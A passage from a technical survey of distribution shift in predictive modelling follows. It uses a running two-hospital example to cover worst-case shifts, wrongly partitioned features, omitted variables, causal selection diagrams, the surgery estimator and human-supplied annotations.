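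Rojas-Carulla and colleagues advise predicting from the invariant features alone. This advice is therefore right for someone who has to prepare for any possible policy, but a company that can confidently rule out large changes loses useful information by following it.

### Finding the worst parameters

For a given $\delta$, Thams and colleagues can estimate the loss by reweighting the source data. Finding the worst $\delta$ this way is difficult, because the estimate is noisy and can have many local peaks. They therefore approximate the loss near the source with a quadratic function. For a single parameter that shifts the log-odds of a test equally for everyone, it is

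$$E_\delta[L]\approx E_P[L]+\delta\,E_P\big[\operatorname{cov}(L,O\mid Y)\big]+\tfrac12\delta^2\,E_P\big[\operatorname{cov}\big(L,(O-E[O\mid Y])^2\mid Y\big)\big].$$

The slope is positive if the model does worse on patients with a test than on other patients with the same diagnosis. All the terms are averages over the source data, so the approximation needs no density ratios. Fast algorithms can find its maximum within a given distance of the source, even with many parameters, but the approximation gets less accurate as that distance grows.

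A test of the approach used a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The shift had 31 parameters, which controlled how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. In 100 simulations, the shifts found by the quadratic method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, while those found by reweighting lowered it to 88.9%. The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96 of the simulations and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

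Reweighting also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it selected, predicting 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%, probably because the search favoured parameters for which the estimate happened to be too low. The quadratic method's predictions for the shifts it selected averaged 86.3%, close to the true 87.4%. With a limit on the parameters four times as large, accuracy fell by an average of 23 points, so the choice of limit largely determines how fragile the classifier appears.

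### How much shift it takes to reverse a conclusion

Another way to deal with the size of the shift is to leave it open and ask how large it must be to overturn a finding. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, do this for the sign of a statistic $\theta$, such as a regression coefficient. They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under the target, and define the directional stability of $\theta$ as

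$$s_Z=\exp\Big(-\inf_Q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big),$$

where the search covers every $Q$ that reverses the sign of $\theta$ while keeping the distribution of everything else given $Z$ fixed. This constraint is the definition of subcovariate shift. A value near 0 means that only an enormous shift in $Z$ could reverse the sign, and a value near 1 means that a tiny one could.

At the first hospital 31% of patients fall ill, and a manager might ask what it would take for the rate to reach one half. Let $\theta$ be the illness rate minus 50%. For an average like this, the measure equals the smallest value over $\lambda$ of $E_P[e^{\lambda m(Z)}]$, where $m(z)$ is the illness rate among patients with $Z=z$, minus 50%. With age as the shifting feature,

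$$s_Z=\min_\lambda\big\{0.8\,e^{-0.32\lambda}+0.2\,e^{0.32\lambda}\big\}=0.80,$$

which corresponds to a rise in the share of older patients from 20% to 50%. If only the distribution of blood pressure can shift, with age and illness given blood pressure fixed, every patient would need to have high blood pressure, and the measure is 0.48. It is 0.83 if both features can shift and 0.92 if the illness rate can change directly. The conclusion is much more vulnerable to a change in the age mix than to one in blood pressure.

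The measure also connects to the earlier question of when weighting matters. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann consider a coefficient in a linear regression where all the features can shift but $Y$ given $X$ cannot. They show that the measure is zero if the linear model is correct and the coefficient is not zero, so no covariate shift can reverse the coefficient's sign. If the true relation is curved, a large enough shift may reverse the slope of the best straight line.

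They illustrate the method with data on national savings rates, in which a larger share of children goes with lower savings. If the distribution of disposable income shifts by a divergence of at most 0.5, they estimate that the coefficient for this relationship stays below −0.2, so it would still be negative. Whether 0.5 is a generous limit depends on how much income distributions differ between countries. They recommend measuring the divergence between existing datasets, such as national surveys, where the age distribution may hardly change while the income distribution changes a lot.

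The divergence between the two hospitals' age distributions is 0.38. The illness rate reaches 50% at a divergence of 0.22, so a manager who knew that hospitals often differ this much in age would not have relied on a rate below 50%.

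## Theory of a wrong partition: which mistakes matter and how much

So far the hospital staff have always been right about which features shift, but they can be wrong in several ways. The table gives an example of each. Unless a row says otherwise, 60% of the second hospital's patients are 65 or older, and blood pressure given age is the same at both hospitals. The estimates assume unlimited data, so they have no sampling error. Without any correction, every estimate would be 30.8%.

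| Mistake | Example | True illness rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a shifting feature stable | High blood pressure is rarer among the second hospital's older patients, but the weights use only age | 46.8% | 56.4% |
| Naming the wrong feature | Only age shifts, but the weights use only blood pressure | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Calling a stable feature shifting | Only age shifts, but the weights use age and blood pressure | 56.4% | 56.4% |
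| Fixing the wrong distribution | The analyst holds overall blood pressure fixed instead of blood pressure given age | 56.4% | 48.1% |
| Missing an unrecorded variable | More of the second hospital's patients smoke, and the records omit smoking | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| Splitting features that shift together | The second hospital selects patients by their number of risk factors, but the weights use only age | 50.0% | 46.2% |

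Only calling a stable feature shifting leaves the estimate correct.

### Why a longer list stays valid

Suppose that subcovariate shift holds with shifting features $Z$, and that a cautious analyst also lists a stable feature $V$ as shifting. Let $W'$ be the stable features that remain. By assumption,

$$Q(v,w',y\mid z)=P(v,w',y\mid z).$$

Summing over $w'$ and $y$ gives $Q(v\mid z)=P(v\mid z)$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

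$$Q(w',y\mid z,v)=P(w',y\mid z,v),$$

which is subcovariate shift with the longer list $(Z,V)$. The analyst can repeat the step for any number of features.

Tasche reaches the same kind of result through density ratios. He proves that the conditional distribution of all other variables given $Z$ is the same in source and target exactly when the density ratio between the two can be written as a function of $Z$ alone. Any function of $Z$ is also a function of $Z$ and $V$, so the property also holds for every set that contains $Z$. He applies the argument within each label to show that sparse joint shift also extends to larger sets.

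The argument does not work in reverse. If the distributions of age and of blood pressure given age have both shifted, the density ratio depends on both variables, so no function of age alone can equal it.

Nesting also holds under reading (B), where the overall distribution of $W$ stays the same, because the distribution of any part of $W$ then stays the same too. It fails under reading (C), which requires only that the relation between the label and a set of features $S$ stay the same. Adding or removing a feature can produce a set whose relation to the label no longer stays the same under the shift.

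### The price of naming too many features

Wrongly classifying blood pressure as a shifting feature reduces precision very little, as the variances calculated earlier show. The loss grows quickly with the number of features, because some groups of patients end up with no records at the first hospital.

For categorical features, Colnet and colleagues show that the resulting bias is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$ times the average size of the effect in the target, where $n$ is the number of source records and $p_{\min}$ is the rarest group's share of the source. Suppose the staff list blood pressure as shifting, along with five other yes-or-no features that are each evenly split and unrelated to anything else. The rarest group is then 0.125% of the first hospital's patients. With 100 records, many groups are empty and contribute nothing to the weighted sum, so the estimated illness rate averages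 23%. Rescaling the weights to make up for the empty groups would bring it to about 46%. With 1,000 records, the estimate averages 54% even without rescaling, and with 10,000 the bias is negligible.

Features that really have shifted but have no bearing on illness cost more. If such a feature $V$ is independent of the features already in the weights, Colnet and colleagues show that including it multiplies the large-sample variance by

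$$\sum_v \frac{q(v)^2}{p(v)}.$$

The factor is 2 for the earlier example of weekend admissions. Five independent features like that would multiply the variance by 32.

Overlap also becomes harder to establish. The more a record contains, the easier it is to guess which hospital it came from, and there is no overlap where the guess is certain. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) proves that, for treated and untreated patients, strict overlap in several settings forces the average difference between the two groups' feature means towards zero as the number of features grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that adding features usually makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but less plausible that the groups overlap. An analyst who lists stable features as shifting also has to check overlap on every combination of the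 listed features, instead of on age alone.

When the target is unknown, a longer list of features that may shift raises the worst-case loss. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) measure this with a certificate $\alpha^*$, the smallest population share for which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. Suppose a regulator accepts error rates up to 25% for the model that uses the four true risks. If only the age mix can shift, the model passes for subpopulations of any size, because its error rate is 18% in both age groups. If blood pressure can also shift freely, the model passes only for subpopulations that contain at least 53% of the patients.

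A short list is also risky. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its error varies much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so a regulator who lists only age could miss a badly served group. But a longer list makes the average loss given $Z$ harder to estimate, and Li and colleagues' guarantees depend on the error of that estimate. They also dispute the guarantees for the estimator behind the sepsis stress test, arguing that Subbaswamy and colleagues misapplied the bias correction and made important errors in the proof. If Li and colleagues are right, the confidence intervals in that test may not have their stated coverage.

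### The bias from naming too few

Suppose that the weights use only blood pressure when age is what shifted. They correctly raise the share of patients with high blood pressure from 48% to 64%, but keep the first hospital's age mix within each blood pressure group. The estimate is

$$0.64\times 0.50+0.36\times 0.131=0.367.$$

Weighting raises the estimate from 0.308 to 0.367, less than a quarter of the way to the true value of 0.564. A million more records would only make the estimate vary less around 0.367.

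A bound on this bias follows from comparing the true target risk with the risk that the analyst calculates. Let $\tilde R(f)$ be the risk under the declared partition, which combines the target's $Q(z)$ with the source's $P(w\mid z)$. If the label's relation to the full record has not changed,

$$R_Q(f)-\tilde R(f)=\int q(z)\int\big[q(w\mid z)-p(w\mid z)\big]\,\ell_f(z,w)\,dw\,dz.$$

For each $z$, the difference in square brackets is positive for some values of $w$ and negative for others, and the two parts cancel in total. The size of either part is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no feature, this is simply the difference in its frequency. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the inner integral is largest when the loss is $M$ wherever the difference is positive and 0 everywhere else. Therefore

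$$\big|R_Q(f)-\tilde R(f)\big|\;\le\;M\,E_{Z\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(Q(w\mid Z),P(w\mid Z)\big)\Big].$$

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* proves a more general bound for weights that are wrong for any reason. The bias is at most the largest absolute loss times the average absolute error of the weights over the source. For a wrong partition, the average error is twice the average total variation distance. Subtracting $M/2$ from every loss removes this factor of 2. It halves the largest absolute loss, and it doesn't change the bias because both sets of weights average 1.

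Now suppose that age has shifted as declared, but that only 40% of the second hospital's older patients have high blood pressure, instead of 80%. Perhaps a local clinic treats it well. The true illness rate is

$$0.6\times(0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.5)+0.4\times 0.18=0.468.$$

The age weights still give 0.564 because they don't depend on blood pressure. The distance is 0.4 for older patients and 0 for younger ones, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with an actual error of 0.096. The bound is loose because it allows for a feature that changes the risk from 0 to 1, while blood pressure changes an older patient's risk by only 0.4, which makes the error 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096.

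An omitted feature therefore matters only if its distribution has changed among patients with the same $Z$ and it also affects the average loss among them. The direction of the bias depends on the loss. The same mistake overstates the illness rate by 9.6 percentage points but understates the error rate of the model based on the four risks by the same amount, since that model is wrong for half of the older patients with normal blood pressure. Its true error rate is 27.6%, but the age weights still give 18%.

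Confidence intervals do not reveal this mistake. With 1,000 records from each hospital, the standard error of the age-weighted illness rate is about 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 60% and excludes the true rate of 46.8%. With 100,000 records from each, it would narrow to 56.0% to 56.8%. However, comparing blood pressure between hospitals within each age group can reveal the mistake.

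### Fixing the wrong distribution

Even if the staff name the right feature, the estimate can still be biased if the analyst misunderstands what they hold fixed. Suppose blood pressure given age is the same at both hospitals, as in reading (A), but the analyst assumes (B) and keeps the overall frequency of high blood pressure at 48%. The analyst also takes the target's age mix within each blood pressure group from the second hospital's admissions. The estimate is then 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.233 = 48.1%, which is 8.3 points too low. The opposite mistake, assuming (A) when (B) is true, gives an estimate 7 points too high.

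Neither reading is safer here, but listing blood pressure as shifting too would protect the analyst under both, because (A) and (B) become ordinary covariate shift when every feature's distribution can change.

There are many such distributions to confuse. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out that the number of marginal and conditional distributions that could shift grows exponentially with the number of features. Age, blood pressure and illness alone have 19, counting every distribution of one or more of them, with or without conditioning on any of the rest. Twenty features and a label have about ten billion. A causal graph reduces the list to one distribution per variable, conditional on that variable's direct causes. The paper's method assumes that the graph is known and includes every relevant variable, so an expert has to supply more than a list of features.

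### When an unrecorded variable moves

Listing every feature as shifting does not protect against a change in $Y$ given $X$. Suppose that in every group of the running example, a smoker's risk is 10 percentage points higher than a non-smoker's, and the share of smokers rises from 20% at the first hospital to 60% at the second. Because smoking isn't recorded, every patient's risk given the recorded features rises by 4 points, and the true illness rate at the second hospital is 60.4%. Weighting by age, blood pressure or both can't correct for those 4 points.

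The calculation multiplies the effect of smoking (0.1) by the change in its frequency (0.4), just as for an omitted recorded feature. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) proves an exact decomposition of this form for treatment effects. The bias equals how strongly an unrecorded variable changes the effect, times the difference in that variable between the populations after adjustment for the recorded ones. The paper expresses both quantities as unitless shares of explained variation, so an analyst can ask whether a conclusion would hold despite an unrecorded variable as strong as, say, blood pressure.

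*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) limits how much the outcome's probability can change between source and target, instead of describing the unrecorded variable. For patients with the same features, neither the probability of falling ill nor that of staying well may change by more than a factor $\Lambda$. The smoking example requires $\Lambda=1.67$, because the chance that an older patient with high blood pressure stays well falls from 10% to 6%. With that limit, the illness rate at the second hospital lies between 48% and 66%. This interval contains the true rate, but more records from the first hospital would not narrow it.

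The paper limits the ratio at every outcome because weaker limits can make the worst case far too pessimistic when a few outcomes are extreme, as with the cost of treatment. A limit on the change in the average outcome still allows arbitrary changes in the rest of the distribution, and a limit on an average divergence allows very large changes in rare cases.

Choosing $\Lambda$ remains a matter of judgment. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) proposes using the observed shift in the features to predict the unobserved shift in $Y$ given $X$, instead of assuming it is zero. For this to work, the two shifts must be related in some regular way, which the definition of covariate shift does not guarantee.

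Unrecorded variables also complicate the advice to predict only from features with an invariant relation to the label. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute two empirical findings to shifts in hidden confounding. Ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed for new environments, and it does better in those environments with all features than with causal ones alone. They also show that adding proxies for the hidden variables can help. A recorded cough does not cause heart attacks, but it may be evidence of smoking, and an analyst who removed it as non-causal would lose that information.

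### When no clean split exists

Some features are calculated from others, such as body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. If a clinic begins to admit only patients with a high index, the distributions of both height and weight change, and so does each one's distribution given the other, so it would be wrong to declare either of them stable. But among patients with the same index, the joint distribution of height and weight stays the same, so the density ratio depends only on the index.

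In the running example, suppose the second hospital selects patients by how many of two risk factors they have, old age and high blood pressure. The shares with zero, one and two risk factors change from 48%, 36% and 16% to 24%, 36% and 40%. The correct weights, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, give an illness rate of 50.0%. Weighting by age alone gives 46.2%, and weighting by blood pressure alone gives 39.7%.

Tasche extends the definition of sparse joint shift to such cases by letting the shifting quantity be any function of the features, such as the length of the feature vector, rather than only a recorded column. The nesting argument still works because the number of risk factors is a function of age and blood pressure, so listing both as shifting is also valid. An expert who knows the selection rule can provide the simpler description.

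Calculated features can also make a declaration contradictory. Suppose the records have a column for the number of risk factors, and the staff declare that age shifts while the joint distribution of blood pressure and the number of risk factors stays fixed. Subtracting blood pressure from the number of risk factors gives the age group, so the distribution of age groups must stay fixed too.

### How dropping a feature destroys covariate shift

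An analyst who is unsure about a feature can do harm by dropping it or recording it more coarsely. The earlier example of predicting from blood pressure alone showed the danger of dropping features. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* gives an example with a single feature, where coarsening it is enough to cause the same problem.

The feature could be a laboratory value. In the source population, 30% of patients are ill, and the value has a mean of 1.5 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In the target population, the value averages 2.5 but the risk of illness at any given value is the same, so 76% of patients are ill. If an analyst records only whether the value exceeds a cut-off, and applies the source's illness rates above and below it to the target, no cut-off gives the right answer. The best gives about 65%. This is too low because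 patients above the cut-off have higher values on average in the target than in the source, so a larger share of them are ill, and the analyst's record doesn't include that difference.

Dropping a whole feature can do even more damage. If the analyst keeps the weekday of admission and discards age and blood pressure, the risk on every weekday is the hospital's overall illness rate, which is 31% at one hospital and 56% at the other.

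Tasche's requirement that the remaining features predict the label as well as the full set is necessary for covariate shift to hold on those features for every possible target. The proof shows that whenever they predict less well, covariate shift fails for some subpopulation of the source. For example, the target could be the first hospital's older patients. Patients with the same full record have the same risk in the source and the target, but among patients with high blood pressure, the risk is 90% for the older ones and 50% overall.

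Label shift is a more robust assumption. If the features have the same distribution among the ill in both populations, and likewise among the healthy, this remains true after the analyst drops or coarsens a feature.

Under reading (C), an analyst can also err by keeping too many features. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) uses the *Markov blanket*, a set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the label. It gives the best prediction in a single environment, but it may include effects of the label that change between environments, such as a test that doctors order when they suspect illness. The *stable blanket* excludes those effects and everything they affect. The paper proves that, among predictors that avoid the forbidden features, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment.

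Low error in several training environments does not show which features are safe to use in the target. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a label with ten recorded causes and a hidden one that flips it in 20% of cases. Another feature nearly reveals the hidden cause in both training environments but is random in the target. A classifier that combines this feature with the ten causes has an error of 1% in one training environment, 4% in the other and 49% in the target. A classifier that uses only the ten causes has an error of 20% in all three. The example also includes an effect of the label that usually copies it, by a mechanism that never changes. Predicting from this effect alone gives errors between 3% and 5% in all three environments, but a rule that admits only causes would discard it.

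### Shifts that the training data never showed

Even a correct list of what will change may not determine how well a predictor will do. Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example with one yes-or-no feature, a label and a hidden common cause. Predicting the opposite of the feature is the best rule in both training environments, with errors of about 11% and 6%. The target environment shares the mechanism behind the label with one training environment and the mechanism behind the feature with the other. The rule's error in the target is still uncertain, because different models of the hidden cause fit the same data. Jalaldoust and colleagues search over all the models that fit the data and the declared causal diagram, and report the highest error under any of them. More source data can't eliminate the remaining range of possible errors.

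*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this uncertainty worsens prediction in a linear model. Each environment adds a different shift to the features, while the coefficients and the noise distribution stay the same. A hidden cause can affect both the features and the label, so the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ can change, which makes the setting broader than covariate shift.

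Suppose several hospitals differ in the ages of their patients but follow the same rules for dosing a drug. Patients who receive one more unit of the drug stay in hospital one day longer on average. The drug might prolong their stay, or doctors might give more of it to sicker patients. A new hospital raises everyone's dose by two units. The average stay rises by two days if the drug prolongs stays, but doesn't change if the doses only reflected how sick patients were. Even if the staff correctly declared that dosing would shift, the old data would not show which explanation was right.

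Measure the dose in standard deviations and call its true effect $\beta$. The analyst knows only that $\beta$ lies between $-C$ and $C$. A model that gives the dose a coefficient $b\ge 0$ has a worst-case squared error of

$$v+(1-b)^2+\gamma'(C+b)^2,$$

where $v$ is the variance that dose can't explain and $\gamma'$ limits the average squared size of the new shift. The middle term is the cost of departing from the slope that fits the old hospitals. The last term is the cost if the true effect has the opposite sign to $b$ and is as large as possible.

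For $C=1$, the best coefficient is $(1-\gamma')/(1+\gamma')$ for $\gamma'$ up to 1, and zero beyond that. With no new shift, it is the full slope of 1. If doses might shift by half a standard deviation, it is 0.6. If they might shift by one standard deviation or more, it is zero, so the model should not use the dose.

Kostin and colleagues prove the general version with many features. Training data identify the true coefficients only along directions in which the training environments differ. If the target can also shift in a new direction, the lowest achievable worst-case error eventually grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. For large enough shifts, the optimal model does not use that direction, which they call abstaining. If the target shifts only in familiar directions, the lowest achievable worst-case error levels off as the shift grows.

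Existing methods can lose their advantage when the distribution shifts in directions not seen in training. *Anchor regression* protects against stronger versions of the shifts seen in training. In the dosing example, the training data contain no such shift, so it would use the same slope of 1 as ordinary regression. Its worst-case penalty would be $4\gamma'$, compared with $\gamma'$ for a model that ignores the dose.

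Kostin and colleagues tested their method on single-cell gene-expression data, using 28 problems in which three genes predict a fourth. For each problem, they trained on untreated cells and on cells with one of the three genes switched off, then tested on mixtures that could include cells with a different gene switched off. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test data contained only the change seen in training. When the test data included new changes, both did worse than ordinary regression, while the new method's error stayed fairly stable as the shifts grew stronger. Real cells need not follow the linear model behind the theory, so the result suggests that the lesson extends somewhat beyond that model. However, the optimality proof covers only the linear case and depends on a limit $C$ that can't be determined from the data.

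## Experiments in which people supply the partition

Doctors at the old hospitals may know why they gave some patients a higher dose, which would settle the question left open by the records in the dosing example. More generally, data from a single environment show each part of a process in only one state, so they can't show which parts will differ elsewhere. A doctor often knows, for example, that another hospital will order tests by its own rules but that a drug will lower blood pressure in the same way there.

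*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) recounts a case in which researchers trained a model on hospitalised pneumonia patients to predict who would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit. The model gave asthmatic patients a lower risk because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Using these predictions to decide admissions would be dangerous, because patients awaiting that decision have not yet received that care. More records from the same hospital would have shown the same pattern, but anyone who knew the admission policy could have seen the problem.

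### Marking the mechanisms that can change

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, build a predictor from this kind of knowledge. The expert draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. The expert then adds a node $S$ with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. This partitions the mechanisms, rather than the features, into those that may change and those assumed to stay the same. The result is a *selection diagram*, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011.

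In their example, a tool diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer. It also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. The records omit smoking, and each hospital has its own prescribing policy:

$$\text{cancer}\leftarrow\text{smoking}\rightarrow\text{aspirin}\leftarrow S,\qquad \text{cancer}\rightarrow\text{pain}\leftarrow\text{aspirin}.$$

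One approach, which Subbaswamy and colleagues call *graph pruning*, is to use only recorded features whose relation to cancer is the same under every policy, as in reading (C). This rules out aspirin use, because the share of smokers among aspirin takers depends on the policy. It also rules out pain alone, because the policy determines which patients have their pain relieved. The only stable choice left is to use no features and predict the overall cancer rate for every patient.

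### Removing the mechanism but keeping the feature

The *surgery estimator* keeps aspirin use as a feature and removes the prescribing policy. It predicts as if someone had assigned aspirin to each patient without regard to smoking. In the notation of causal inference this is $do(A)$, and in the diagram it deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from $S$. With $T$ for cancer, $C$ for chest pain and $A$ for aspirin,

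$$P(T\mid C,do(A))\;\propto\;P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A).$$

Neither factor on the right depends on the policy, and an analyst can estimate both from one hospital's records.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Half of all patients smoke, and 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 25% of all patients have it. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, 60% and 10% do. Doctors at the first hospital give aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and doctors at the second give it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers. The table gives the predictions that each method learns at the first hospital for a patient who takes aspirin and still has chest pain. It also gives each method's mean squared error over all patients at each hospital.

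| Method | Predicted risk for this patient | Error, first hospital | Error, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded features | 76% | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Surgery estimator | 67% | 0.137 | 0.132 |
| No features (pruning) | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The surgery estimator is slightly worse than the ordinary model where the policy is familiar and better where the policy has reversed. It is not exactly right at either hospital, since this patient's true risk is 76% at the first and 53% at the second. It would be right at a hospital where aspirin was unrelated to smoking. Stability means the analyst would learn the same rule under any of these hospitals' policies.

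The estimator also depends on what the expert marks as able to change. Suppose that 80% of a third hospital's patients smoke, and that its doctors ignore smoking when they prescribe. The patient's risk there is 76%, but the estimator still gives 67%, because the expert didn't mark smoking as able to change. If the expert went too far and also marked the causes of chest pain, the estimator could use neither feature and would give 25% again.

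With more variables, unrecorded causes can make the distribution after an intervention impossible to calculate from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues use an existing algorithm that either returns a formula for this distribution or proves that none exists. They run the algorithm with every subset of the unmarked features and keep the formula with the lowest loss on held-out source data. They prove that a stable surgery estimator exists whenever pruning can find a stable set of features, and the aspirin example shows that one can also exist when pruning cannot find such a set.

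Surgery can work even when the label's mechanism changes, in which case no set of features is stable. The estimator then drops $P(T)$ and relies only on the effects of the disease. The drawback is that this treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, which raises the patient's predicted risk to 86%.

The surgery estimator is the best of the stable predictors. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that it also has the lowest worst-case squared error of any predictor in two cases. In the first, the estimator reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution, and in the second, its formula does not involve the marked variables, but the aspirin example fits neither case.

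### Results in simulations and on bicycle rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues first simulated linear data from the aspirin diagram. They compared the surgery estimator with ordinary least squares and with the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which tests for stable features by comparing environments. The two competitors used 1,000 records from each of ten environments, while the surgery estimator used 1,000 records from one. Over 500 repetitions with 100 test environments each, only the surgery estimator was consistently stable. The Rojas-Carulla method should have selected no features, but in 70% of the runs it selected all of them and so behaved like least squares. Least squares did better than the stable methods when the test environment's policy was close to the training policies.

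These simulations favour surgery because it had the correct diagram. The shifts were also extreme. The coefficient linking smoking to aspirin ranged from −100 to 100 in the tests but was mostly between −2 and 2 in training.

The test on real data used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, with temperature, "feels-like" temperature, wind speed and humidity as features. For each of two years, the researchers trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. They drew the diagram themselves and marked the mechanisms for temperature, wind speed and humidity as changing with the season. They also tested anchor regression.

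The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Its mean squared error over all eight averaged 34.7, compared with 33.9 for least squares, 33.5 for anchor regression and 38.3 for the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that surgery tended to win in the third and fourth seasons, when least squares did badly. It won three of those four tests but lost the other by its widest margin, with an error of 54.8 against 47.7. The diagram may have been wrong, or the seasonal shifts may have been too small for stability to help. The errors are not enough to distinguish these explanations without a known diagram.

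In their 2019 follow-up, Subbaswamy and colleagues mark single arrows, rather than whole mechanisms, as unstable and rank three ways to remove them. Choosing features is the crudest, because it often discards stable information too. Intervening on a variable removes all the arrows into it. Computing a counterfactual, such as what a test result would have been if the patient had been healthy, can remove a single arrow, though an earlier method of this kind required linear mechanisms. As in Thams and colleagues' laboratory-testing example, stability can reduce accuracy in the average environment.

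Data from several environments can replace part of the expert's diagram. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for inferring which features keep their relation to the label when the environment changes. The method does not require knowing the diagram or what the change acts on. The paper divides the error into a transfer bias, caused by relations that change, and an incomplete-information bias, caused by leaving out useful features. The method eliminates the transfer bias at the risk of increasing the incomplete-information bias, as pruning did in the aspirin example. It needs unlabeled target data and assumes that the change of environment does not act directly on the label.

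### Asking crowdworkers about a missing variable

Sometimes the variable that shifts is missing from the data. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) asked crowdworkers to supply it. The researchers assume that the distribution of the label given both the recorded features $x$ and an unrecorded variable $c$ stays the same, although its distribution given $x$ alone may change. If the data included $c$, this would be ordinary covariate shift.

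Crowdworkers see a training example with its label and describe, in their own words, what else might explain the label. Software turns each description into a vector, so that similar descriptions lie close together. Training then uses the estimator of Duchi and colleagues, which shifts some of the loss from examples with unusually high loss to similar ones. Here, the distance between examples includes the distance between their descriptions. If the descriptions separate smokers from non-smokers, high losses among smokers can't easily spread to non-smokers with the same records, and training has to reduce them. The finished model uses only $x$, so nobody has to annotate new patients.

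The descriptions don't have to name the true variable. Srivastava and colleagues bound the extra worst-case loss by how well smooth functions can translate between the descriptions and $c$. But the annotators must see the label. In a simulation, a model predicted pregnancy from symptoms that patients might lie about and from a noisier clinical measurement. The model learned to rely on the clinical measurement when the researchers used the label to draw each patient's truthfulness, but robustness did not improve when they drew it without the label.

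In the first experiment with real annotators, Srivastava and colleagues took 4,000 images of handwritten digits, rotated about 10% of them and partly covered another 10%. Workers described what transformation they thought had happened to each image. Every test image was upside down. The second experiment used police stops in New York, and the model predicted from the officers' stated reasons whether a stop led to an arrest. Of the training stops, 80% were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers explained why they thought the police had stopped the person and had or had not made an arrest.

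| Training method | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | 60.5% |
| Earlier DRO methods | 41–43% | no gain |
| With crowdworkers' descriptions | 48% | 62% |
| With the true missing variable | 52% | about 64% |
| With shuffled descriptions | 42% | no gain |

The control with shuffled descriptions shows that the gain came from what the workers wrote, not from the change in the training objective. On the digits, the workers' descriptions provided more than half of the benefit of knowing the true variable. However, the workers were asked about a transformation, so they knew what kind of variable to look for.

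The police result is harder to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues report that the officers' reasons alone predicted a stop's location with 61.3% accuracy, and that adding the workers' words raised this to 64.8%, while adding the arrest outcome instead raised it to 65.9%. Since the workers had seen the outcome, their words may have improved accuracy by reflecting that outcome, without adding any knowledge of how policing differs between boroughs.

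*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses unrecorded variables without involving people. It bounds how much a language model's performance can worsen because of variables the model can't detect in the text. Developers can use the bound to evaluate a model without target labels, or minimise it in training.

### Altering the training examples

Experts can also build their knowledge into the training data. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) train image and sound classifiers on altered copies of the training examples. They alter features that vary between environments but have no real connection to the label, and preserve features that also vary but help predict it. In photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, for instance, the number of trees in the background varies by camera but is irrelevant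 to the species. The habitat also varies by camera, but a photograph from a Kenyan savanna is much more likely to contain an elephant than one from a Guatemalan forest.

| Task | Alteration | Best competing method | Targeted alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in photographs | Paste the animal onto a background from a camera that has also recorded its species | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Vary the colour of the stain | 75.3 | 90.5 |
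| Bird species in recordings | Paste the call into another recording from the same region and vary the sound level | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The scores are for cameras, hospitals and microphones absent from the training data. The tumour scores are the percentage of correct answers, and the animal and bird scores are macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight. The competing methods included general-purpose alterations, such as blending or masking images, and methods meant to stop a model from using anything that differs between environments.

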